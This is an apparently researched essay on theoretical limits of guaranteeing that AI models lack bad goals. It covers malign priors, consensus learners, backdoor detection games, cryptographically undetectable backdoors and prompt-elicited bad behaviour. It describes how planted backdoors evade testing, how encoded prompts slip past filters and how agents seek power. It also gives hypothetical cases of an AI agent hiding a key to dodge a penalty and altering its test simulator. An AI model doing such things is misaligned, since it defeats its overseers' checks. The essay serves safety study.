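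Goals are probably harder to keep out of a model than knowledge. Teaching a model an unfamiliar subject takes a lot of text, because the text has to supply each new fact. A goal can be built from concepts the model already has, and Carlsmith estimates that about 50 bits would be enough to specify one. Filtering out the concept of harm would not solve this, because a good goal needs that concept too.

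Tests of harmful fine-tuning often measure whether a model answers malicious requests rather than whether it has acquired a harmful goal. A model that no longer refuses may simply do whatever its users ask, with no harmful aim. BECON's low scores therefore show that the model kept refusing for longer, which is weaker evidence about what goals it could acquire.

Conditioning might be more useful against goals that a model picks up by accident, because the designer only has to change which of two solutions is quicker to learn, and nobody is trying to undo the change. In the earlier example of harmful medical advice, 80% of the improvement came from the model becoming generally harmful. If the designer could rescale the starting weights so that a unit of change in that direction improved the fit by 0.5 instead of 2, that share would fall to 20%. But the designer has to know in advance which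 direction to slow down, much as inoculation prompting requires a developer to name the unwanted trait.

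## Learners with proved limits on the influence of bad hypotheses

A designer can prove a limit on how far bad hypotheses can influence a learner's actions while still letting the learner consider them, rather than making them slower to learn or less likely. Researchers became interested in such proofs partly because they worried about an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis.

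### Hypotheses that predict well to gain influence

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by a weighted vote among all programs that have predicted the sequence correctly so far. The weights come from a simplicity prior over programs called the universal prior. If a program of k bits generates the data, the vote makes at most k mistakes. Each mistake removes programs with at least half of the remaining weight, while the true program keeps its weight of 2^(−k), so after k mistakes no other program remains.

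This bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. A program that predicts correctly for years and then gives one false prediction in an emergency adds only one mistake. Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior contains many programs that would do this on purpose, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Even Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, can produce rich patterns. Intelligent beings could appear in such a universe and work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make part of their universe reproduce that person's data, and later change a prediction to suit themselves.

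The argument requires such a program to be about as short as the honest one. An honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data come from, such as a particular camera, which probably takes up most of its length. The beings can put their output where a short program can read it, and they can find the camera by reasoning. However, the length of their program must also account for their choice of this camera over the others they might have copied. If specifying the camera takes the honest program 300 bits, the malign hypothesis starts with about a million times the honest one's weight if the beings' output and choice take 280 bits, but only about a millionth if they take 320. Nobody knows the real numbers. Beings with different aims might also compete to influence the same prediction, and the overall effect of this is unclear.

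*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. A reply to that post accepts that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the learner that contains it, but considers this a weak requirement because most problems have both slow and fast solutions.

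Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes another objection. If the universal prior is the right way to reason, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then people should believe this too, and the prediction is not an attack. Wyeth used to find this convincing but has partly changed his mind. One commenter on the post suggests that the problem lies in how people use the predictions, because the beings gain nothing by manipulating someone who would refuse to act on manipulated predictions. But as another commenter replies, that person needs a model of the situation before deciding anything, and the model has to come from somewhere.

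Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that no known measure of complexity gives a prior that excludes such hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicts human text already has to describe agents with goals and plans, so a hidden agent may need hardly any extra bits. If complexity is measured by the number of logic gates, memorising every answer takes exponentially many gates, so the smallest circuit may well be a sophisticated algorithm. Penalising slow computation doesn't help if the system runs for a long time. For example, a hypothesis that controls traffic lights and must crack a password before it can do harm can spread that calculation over months, doing a little at each step.

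### A learner that acts only on agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that limits the influence of bad hypotheses without having to identify them. The learner copies a demonstrator, such as a person, in an environment that never restarts. Earlier proofs about imitation learning covered only environments that restart, like a driving task in which the learner gets a new car after every crash.

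The learner has a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and a prior weight for each. A model gives a probability for every possible action, given everything that has happened so far. At each step the learner does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
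3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action.
4. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose that three models have equal weights and α is 0.1, so the learner keeps all three.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.3 |

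The learner takes *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.6. If it asks and the demonstrator chooses *a*, the weights become 0.5, 0.43 and 0.07, and the learner drops model 3. If models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities at the next step, the learner then takes *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1.

A malign model can only agree with the other models or make the learner ask the demonstrator. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the learner keeps, the probability that the learner takes an action without asking is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. The learner therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, even if every other model recommends it.

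Asking can still make some actions more likely than they should be. Suppose that model 1 is the true policy. The learner takes b unasked with probability 0.3. It asks with probability 0.6, and the demonstrator then chooses b with probability 0.3, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The total is 0.48, compared with 0.3 under the demonstrator alone. In general, if θ is the probability of asking, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over many steps, so the learner can keep unlikely events unlikely only if it asks less and less often.

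### How strong the bounds are

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, let |A| be the number of actions, and let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t. The theorem on questions bounds the expected sum of their cubes:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the probability that the learner asks must fall toward zero, though the learner may never stop asking altogether.

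The theorem on bad events concerns an event B in the first t steps that would have probability p if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the learner, while the true policy stays among the kept models, is at most

t²s / ( log(t²s/(27p)) − 3·log log(1 + t^(2/3)·s^(1/3)/(3·p^(1/3))) )³.

This bound approaches zero as p does. It assumes that the consequences of an action don't depend on whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

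Both theorems require the true policy to be on the learner's list. The true policy also has to stay among the kept models, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it always does so with probability at least

1 − α/w.

The designer therefore has to set α well below w, but w is the weight of a policy the designer does not know. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w. They also acknowledge that in many settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly.

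With realistic numbers, the bounds are extremely weak. Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, so that the true policy always stays among the kept models with probability at least 99%. Then s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and the theorem would allow the learner to ask at every step up to that number. Over a thousand steps, the bound on bad events falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10 to the power of −7 million. If α stays in proportion to w, s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so under a simplicity prior each extra bit in the description of the true policy multiplies s by about 16. Letting the demonstrator act alone at first can help by raising the weight of the true policy, but only if the other models make clearly different predictions during that time.

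The learner did much better in a small simulation than the theorem guarantees. An imaginary travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the learner has 531,441 models of the agent's habits. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps call for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the learner asked about 487 times on average, while the theorem's limit for this case is more than 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. No clients quit, as they would have if the recommendations had clearly departed from the mixture they wanted. However, the simulation fully met the main assumption, because the agent's real habits were among the learner's models.

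The guarantee also limits only events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted alone. If the demonstrator has a bad goal, the learner will copy the resulting behaviour.

### Neural networks and the cost of asking

Michael Cohen announced this result in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Demski, whose prospectus calls it "the consensus algorithm", was much less optimistic. The same idea applies to any collection of hypotheses, such as 100 neural networks from separate training runs. If at least one of them is harmless and always correct, the others cannot make the system do anything that one would not do.

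Training and running a hundred networks takes about a hundred times as much computation as training and running one. Cohen replied that finding the best hypothesis already requires comparing it with many others, so keeping the runners-up adds little computation. This is true of an ideal Bayesian learner, but as Demski pointed out, gradient descent adjusts a single network step by step and has no list of runners-up. Earlier versions of the same network would be a poor substitute, since they would probably share its faults.

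Separate training runs may share faults too. If each network had an independent 90% chance of being malign, the chance that all 100 were malign would be only about 0.003%. But if whatever makes one run malign affects them all, that chance could be close to 90%. Evan Hubinger argued that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly. The random seed changed which object the maze agents preferred, but a hundred agents trained on CoinRun would often make the same mistake of running past the coin.

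A more basic disagreement concerned the assumption that one model is exactly right. Demski imagined a learner that imitates a woman called Sally, where none of its models describes her completely. A harmless model predicts her opinions about flowers, and a malign one predicts her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the harmless model may lose so much weight that the learner drops it. Once only malign models remain, they can all predict the same harmful action. Cohen answered that some realistic harmless model will be the best one, and the argument can apply to that model instead. But if every model is only approximately right, which model is best could keep changing forever.

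Cohen and Demski also disagreed about whether malign models could exploit the learner's requests for help. Such models cannot determine the learner's action, but they can influence when it asks. A self-driving car might ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen argued that a model can force an unnecessary question only by predicting the demonstrator badly, which lowers its weight. He also suggested warning the person a few steps before a likely question. Demski thought that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could still exploit its influence over the timing, and that a driver who had stopped paying attention would do worse than one who had been driving all along. Avoiding this would require someone to stay attentive for as long as the system is in use. The objection is less serious for tasks such as answering email, where the system can wait for a reply.

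In the comments on Demski's prospectus, Vanessa Kosoy writes that some version of the consensus algorithm can control malign hypotheses if the prior is good enough. She expects a trade-off between safety and capability, and would use the resulting system only to help design a better one. The consensus rule controls only the hypotheses' predictions, so her approach needs a separate defence against hypotheses that attack the computer they run on, for example by corrupting its memory. Hubinger adds that the inductive bias of neural networks could favour malign hypotheses even if the universal prior does not.

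Kosoy and Hubinger also discussed how to get a similar guarantee from a single network. Kosoy proposed training it on artificial environments drawn from a computable simplicity prior. The network would gain reward for correct predictions, lose reward for confident mistakes, and receive nothing for abstaining. If the real world were another draw from the same prior, the network could not distinguish deployment from training. After n runs without a serious mistake, each as long as the deployment, the probability of a serious mistake in deployment would be on the order of 1/n, so reducing it to one in a million would take about a million such runs. Hubinger doubted that a system trained this way would be useful without real data, such as text from the internet, which could reveal whether the system was still in training. Like Cohen's, the proposal depends on a prior that includes the real world.

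### Detecting a rare change in a single function

The consensus algorithm compares many hypotheses, but a developer usually has only one trained network and wants to know whether it will behave badly on a particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a function behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. The game has four steps:

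1. An attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a class F. Each function gives a yes-or-no answer.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F, which must give a different answer from f at x* but may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

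The defender can examine the complete description of the function and draw more inputs from D. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The random trigger is essential. In the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew x* before choosing f could pick the f that answers 1 only at x*, and an f* that answers 1 only at some other random input. With either function, the defender would almost always see a randomly chosen function from this class and an input on which it answers 0. No strategy could then do better than guessing, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

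With unlimited computing time, the VC dimension d determines how well the defender can do. The highest possible confidence is, up to a constant C,

1 − C·d·ε

and never less than 1/2. A strategy that achieves this trains learners on several samples of inputs, labelled by the function the defender received, and has each learner predict the answer on the suspicious input. If most of them disagree with the function, the defender concludes that it has a backdoor. The samples must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f* differ. For example, if d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, samples of 20,000 work well. Each has at most a 20% chance of containing such an input, and the best learners have an average error of at most 10/20,000, or 0.05%. With enough samples, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

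If ε is as large as 1/d, the no-free-lunch argument applies. The attacker takes d inputs that F can label in every possible way, labels them at random, and changes only the label at x*, so the defender can only guess.

The best general learner for this strategy takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently PAC learnable and ε is small enough, a polynomial-time learner can replace the general one. Christiano and colleagues use this replacement to prove that efficient learnability implies efficient defendability.

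The converse fails for a set of 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, each with completely random answers. Almost any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no nearly identical function to choose and the defender wins trivially. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because the answers it has seen do not help it predict others. This proof uses a random oracle, an idealised source of random answers that every program can consult. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary cryptographic function could replace it. They also describe a less trivial version in which every function may have one listed exception. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the listed exception.

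Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf that is k checks deep with probability 2^(−k). In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability of reaching a leaf 20 or more checks deep is therefore at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

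Suppose that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k* in f*. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both paths also gets different results from the two trees. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k*)) of all inputs. If ε is 2^(−40), then k + k* must be at least 40. Since k is almost always below 20, k* is almost always above 20. The defender can therefore evaluate the tree once on the trigger, without any training, and reject the tree if the leaf is at least 20 questions deep.

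Efficient defence may be impossible for more powerful classes. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a logic circuit so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

They intend the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which f is a cooperative system, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. The analogy is imperfect because training does not insert a backdoor at a random input. Any trigger would come from the network's architecture and training data, and learners the defender trains on similar data might acquire the same trigger. Similarly, in CoinRun, new agents trained on the original levels to copy an agent that runs right would probably also run past a coin in the middle of a level, so a majority vote would not detect the error.

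The check on decision trees avoids this problem because it examines how the function reaches its answer. A similar check might find the part of a network that detects whether it is in training, but few such methods exist. Developers also know how they trained the system and on which data, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the construction with scrambled circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's original secret key could easily find the trigger.

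### Priors that a computer could use

Consensus-based guarantees need a prior that gives the truth reasonable weight and that a computer can handle, which rules out the universal prior. Cohen and colleagues make their learner computable by limiting its models to programs that run in linear time, but 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits could still be such programs, far too many to check.

AISI therefore asks whether someone can devise a practical, computable prior that favours short descriptions. An agent using it should be able to find the best plan, and that plan's Bayesian regret, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. Bayesian regret is the average regret over all environments, weighted by prior probability. The aim is to prove results about agents that could run on the hardware of the largest current systems. AISI mentions two of Kosoy's proposals as possible starting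 points, string machines (2023) and compositional polytope-MDPs (2022), but says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

Even with such a prior, a bound on average regret would only weakly limit regret in unlikely environments. Regret is never negative, so if the average is r, the regret in an environment with prior weight v is at most r/v. Suppose the largest possible regret is 1 and the real world has prior weight 2^(−20). An average regret of 0.001 then limits regret in the real world to about 1,000, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 in the real world, the average would have to be below about one in ten million.

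## Limits on any guarantee that a goal cannot be learned

A better prior would tighten the bounds on regret and on Cohen's learner, but some obstacles remain for any learner. To guarantee that a system lacks a bad goal, someone has to describe what counts as a bad goal and check the system or its design. Even a system with a harmless goal may pursue a harmful one as a means to it, and a system that predicts people may acquire their goals from its training text.

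### What Rice's theorem forbids

Suppose a company wants a checker V that reads the code of any program and always determines correctly whether the program would ever take an item from the warehouse. No such checker can exist. Someone could write a program that runs V on its own code, takes an item if V's verdict is "never takes an item", and otherwise does nothing. V is then wrong about this program whatever its verdict. (Any program can obtain a copy of its own code, so this one is possible.)

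Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every property of behaviour. Let P be a set that contains some, but not all, computable functions, where a function may be undefined on inputs for which its program never stops. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in P. The proof is the same, except that the program computes a function outside P if V outputs "in P", and a function in P otherwise.

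The theorem covers only what a program does, not how it is described. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The theorem does apply to an acquired goal, because such a goal concerns how the program behaves in new situations.

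However, a checker can be right every time it answers if it is allowed to give no answer for some programs. For example, it could approve only programs that contain no instruction for moving the robot's arm and give no answer for the rest. Many harmless programs would go unapproved, but a company that ran only approved programs would be safe from theft.

A designer can also avoid the problem by building systems that are safe by construction. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives a simple example. A judge function J(i, o) returns 1 if the output o is acceptable for the input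 i, and 0 otherwise. Whenever J rejects the network's output, the system instead returns a fixed output that J accepts, so every output the system returns satisfies J, whatever the network has learned.

J can only evaluate an output once the network has produced it, so the network must always stop. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but an agent that runs it in a loop may not, and Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the loop to end. J also evaluates each output separately, so it could approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. The network may still have a bad goal, since the filter only limits how the system can act on that goal.

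Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude from results of this kind in *Impossibility Results in AI* that a 100% guarantee of security is impossible. That is true of a guarantee for arbitrary programs, but the filtered network is 100% guaranteed to satisfy J.

For a single network with inputs of L bits, even the general question is decidable, because someone could test all 2ᴸ inputs. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible images of just 16 by 16 black or white pixels. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest cases. For one type of transformer, the worst cases require exponential memory. A designer may still be able to choose networks that are easy to verify.

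In a single-author preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that building systems to halt is not enough if they can rewrite themselves. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. But this result again concerns arbitrary modifications. A designer could have the system reject any change that lacks a proof of safety, although it would also reject many good changes.

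### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Christiano and colleagues used specially scrambled circuits to show that a defender may be unable to recognise a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already hidden backdoors in more ordinary classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans, and the company secretly wants to sell approvals.

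One method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The company changes the classifier to give the answer the company wants whenever certain minor digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest. Otherwise the classifier works as before. The company can now get almost any customer approved by altering a few digits. The bank cannot find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. If one string in 2¹²⁸ passes the check, a billion random tests have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including one that passes.

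Someone who read the code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second method that works even if the bank has the complete network and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of learner, both of which start by computing many random features of the input. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish the result from a network made with truly random numbers, if certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden groups in large random graphs, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

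A guarantee that a training algorithm avoids a bad goal for nearly every random seed is therefore of little use if somebody else picks the seed. The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished classifier. Suppose a future training method produced only classifiers that resist small changes to their input. No efficient test could tell one of these from a classifier with this kind of backdoor, even though a small change to any input could reverse the backdoored classifier's answer.

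The bank could protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm, but this works only if the bank is buying computing power and doesn't need the company's expertise. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to each application helps if the bank knows how large the company's alterations can be, but a company that knows about the noise can design a backdoor that withstands it.

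A trainer has to plant all these backdoors deliberately. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature check by accident, and a developer who controls the whole training process has evidence about that process that the bank lacks. But if someone else trained the model, failing to find a bad goal is weak evidence that it has none.

### When learnability depends on set theory

Standard mathematics cannot always settle whether a learner exists for a given problem. *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner that sees numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and must return a finite set that will contain nearly all future draws.

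For whole numbers this is easy, because the learner can return the set of all numbers up to the largest it has seen. After m draws, the next draw exceeds them all with probability at most 1/(m + 1), since each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. With 99 examples, the set misses at most 1% of future draws on average.

This method fails for the real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any number except 0. Ben-David and colleagues allow any distribution that puts all its probability on a list of such numbers, possibly an infinite one. They prove that this problem is learnable if and only if

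2^ℵ₀ < ℵ_ω.

Here ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size, and so on, while ℵ_ω is the smallest size larger than all of these. The left-hand side is the number of real numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, neither prove nor refute this inequality.

The journal version was titled *Learnability can be undecidable*. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent", because "undecidable" usually means that no algorithm can answer a question, as in Rice's theorem. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, goes further and calls the task impossible. Even if the inequality holds, the learner depends on infinitely many arbitrary choices and is not recognisable as an algorithm. Hart proves that no learner can be Borel measurable, a mild condition that excludes such arbitrary functions.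 He adds that rational numbers would do just as well in applications, and the easy method works for them once someone has listed them.

More examples have followed, including *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), which describes a class with a VC dimension of only two for which the ZFC axioms don't determine whether a certain kind of learner exists. But Ben-David and colleagues say that their own case may not arise in practice, and computers store only finitely many different numbers, so their result poses no real obstacle to a guarantee about a particular machine. It does rule out a single measure like the VC dimension that would settle learnability for every kind of problem.

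### Describing what to exclude

Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge function J. An exclusion has the same problem, because the designer has to describe the set B of bad goals, and that description can be wrong in the same ways as a reward function.

Suppose the designer of a CoinRun learner knows about the goal "go right" and puts it in B. The character always starts at the far left in training, so the goal "get as far from the start as possible" earns reward on exactly the same transitions. Nobody thought of that goal, so it isn't in B. An agent with either goal runs past a coin in the middle of the level. The two agents behave differently only if the character starts somewhere else. For instance, if it starts at the right-hand end, the agent that wants to go right stays there and the other runs left.

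If the learner gave "go right" a probability of 60% and the other two goals 20% each, removing "go right" would raise the probability of "get the coin" from 20% to 50%. That is an improvement, but the guarantee covers only the goal the designer named.

The designer could instead define B by behaviour, as every goal that would lead an agent past a coin. This definition covers both bad goals, but to apply it, someone has to work out how an agent with each candidate goal would act on levels missing from the training data. A designer who had thought of those levels could add them to the data.

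Training a classifier to recognise bad goals from examples creates the same difficulty for the classifier. The examples come from situations the designer thought of, and many classifiers fit them. The inductive bias of the classifier's learning algorithm determines which one training produces. To rule out bad classifiers, the designer would then have to describe what makes a classifier bad.

The description need not be exact, since a designer can exclude far more goals than necessary as long as something useful remains. A rule that allows reward only on transitions where the character touches an object would exclude both of the bad goals but keep "get the coin". It would also allow "touch the right-hand wall" if the wall counts as an object. Broad exclusions work best when the designer doesn't need most goals to be learnable, as with a system that has one narrow task.

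Even with a perfect description of B, a penalty in the training objective would not guarantee that the learner avoids it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attribute a trained model's shortfall from the best possible score to three sources: the network may be unable to represent the best function, the data are only a sample, and the optimiser stops before it finds the best fit to them. None of these contributions can be negative, and in practice none is exactly zero, so they conclude that the model almost certainly falls short of its objective. This doesn't establish that the shortfall involves a goal in B, but it does mean that a guarantee has to come from something other than the penalty.

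### Excluded aims as means

A goal outside B can still make an agent act as a goal inside B would. Suppose a chest yields one coin a day to whoever opens it, and there is only one key. An agent has just opened the chest. Each evening that the agent has the key, it can keep the key or hang it on a hook for others to use. If the key is on the hook, someone else takes it first half the time, uses it the next day and hangs it up again that evening. The agent's reward is 1 for each coin it collects and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9.

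| Policy | Expected coins on later days | Value, with today's coin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 1 a day | 1 + 9 × 1 = 10 |
| Return the key every evening | 0.5 a day | 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 |

(The factor 9 is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ….) The best policy is to keep the only key forever, although the reward function doesn't refer to the key. A designer who had excluded every goal that refers to the key would still see this behaviour.

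At γ = 0 the agent would have no reason to prefer either policy. The designer could also add a penalty for each night that the agent holds the key. Keeping it for one more night adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the expected discounted reward, so any larger penalty makes returning it the better choice. But if the agent can hide the key under a floorboard, the penalty no longer applies, because nobody is holding the key. The designer then has to specify which means are bad as well as which goals are bad.

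Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many different goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified version of the game Pac-Man, going left kills the player, while going right lets the player get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in four.

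Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. It compares a smaller set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B′. Suppose that for every setting of the agent's parameters that makes A more likely than B′, n permutations of the setting make B′ more likely than A. Suppose also that all the permuted settings are allowed and that no two of them coincide. Then among the permutations of any setting, at least n times as many favour B′ as favour A. This follows by counting, because each setting that favours A has n settings of its own that favour B′. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. An agent that always takes the same action whatever its parameters doesn't meet the condition, but Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learners will meet it more often as they become more useful.

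The theorem counts settings but doesn't account for how likely anyone is to choose them or training is to produce them, so it has the same weakness as the arguments based on counting schemers.

The theorem requires that all permuted settings be allowed, so designers can avoid it by restricting the set of utility functions. If they allow only functions that rank "shut down when asked" highest, swapping that outcome's utility with another's gives a function outside the set. As with any restricted class, this works only if "shut down when asked" is described correctly.

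### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers usually correct an agent's bad methods after discovering them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and loses reward for outages. Safety sensors cause most outages by shutting equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator that tests its code. A designer can forbid each of these actions, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

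They support this with a lower bound on how much a reward function must contain about what the designer wants. The true reward r* lies between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises a substitute r̂ that is fixed before it learns about its environment. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. The threshold lies between the value of acting without any information and the much lower value of skilfully optimising an unrelated reward. To stay above the threshold on average, the substitute must satisfy

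I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

where I is the information that r̂ carries about r*, and p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as V† rises further above the typical result of optimising an unrelated reward.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group, unknown in advance, will be attainable. The substitute then has to rank a safe outcome first in every group, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as finding one safe outcome.

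The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If V† is 0.5 and the typical result of optimising an unrelated reward corresponds to 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is little compared with the data developers already use. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures, with terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome completely takes more information than picking out a safe one, particularly if many outcomes are safe.

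The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one blackout reveals nothing about the reward of another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between them. Here p is the probability of reaching a group, which can be much higher. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would often stay low, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

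Both theorems are about an agent that fully optimises a fixed reward over outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising even a substitute reward with very little information can do better than uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. They suggest that the designer could also keep updating the reward while the agent works. They leave open what happens in a trained system whose weights no longer change, which may not be optimising a reward at all.

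### Goals that a prompt brings out

A language model learns to predict text written by all kinds of people. To continue a thief's diary well, it has to predict what the thief would do next, including in situations that no diary in its training data describes. That requires some representation of the thief's aims, or something that serves the same function. A learner that couldn't represent such aims would predict these texts poorly, so preventing a model from representing them conflicts with training it to predict text.

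A prompt can make a language model pursue a goal without any change to its weights. If the model can operate a robot and its prompt reads like the start of a thief's diary, the most likely continuation may be a theft. A guarantee about a language model therefore has to cover every prompt as well as every data set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

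Yotam Wolf and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in 2023. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well behaved one, with weight 1 − α. A prompt s changes the odds between them to

(α / (1 − α)) · (P_bad(s) / P_good(s)).

Suppose the bad component's initial weight, α, is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component. After six sentences the two components have about equal weight, and after nine the bad one is ahead by about 1,000 to 1. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and the components remain distinguishable in this way, a long enough prompt can bring the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to the bad component's. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so in this example, if training reduced α to one in a trillion, an attacker would need only six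 more sentences.

The main objection is that a real model may not behave like such a mixture. An honest assistant also receives malicious messages, so a well-trained component may assign them as much probability as a bad one does. The ratio of the two probabilities would then be close to 1 for each sentence, and the prompt would provide hardly any evidence for the bad component. The theorem also requires that prompts can be as long as necessary, whereas an operator can limit their length or screen them.

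Reducing α to exactly zero would be safer, but common training methods don't do this. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies methods that preserve support, meaning that any response with a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty is an example, because at its optimum it multiplies each response's original probability by a positive factor. With a reward of −10 and a penalty weight of 1, a response that started at one in a thousand ends up at roughly one in 20 million. A positive probability is little danger by itself, since a random typist also has a positive chance of producing any text. Wolf and colleagues' argument must also assume that a prompt can raise that probability.

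Screening prompts and responses can also fail, because a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker might encode a request in a way that only the model can decode. The operator could refuse every message that the filter cannot interpret, but this would also block some harmless ones.
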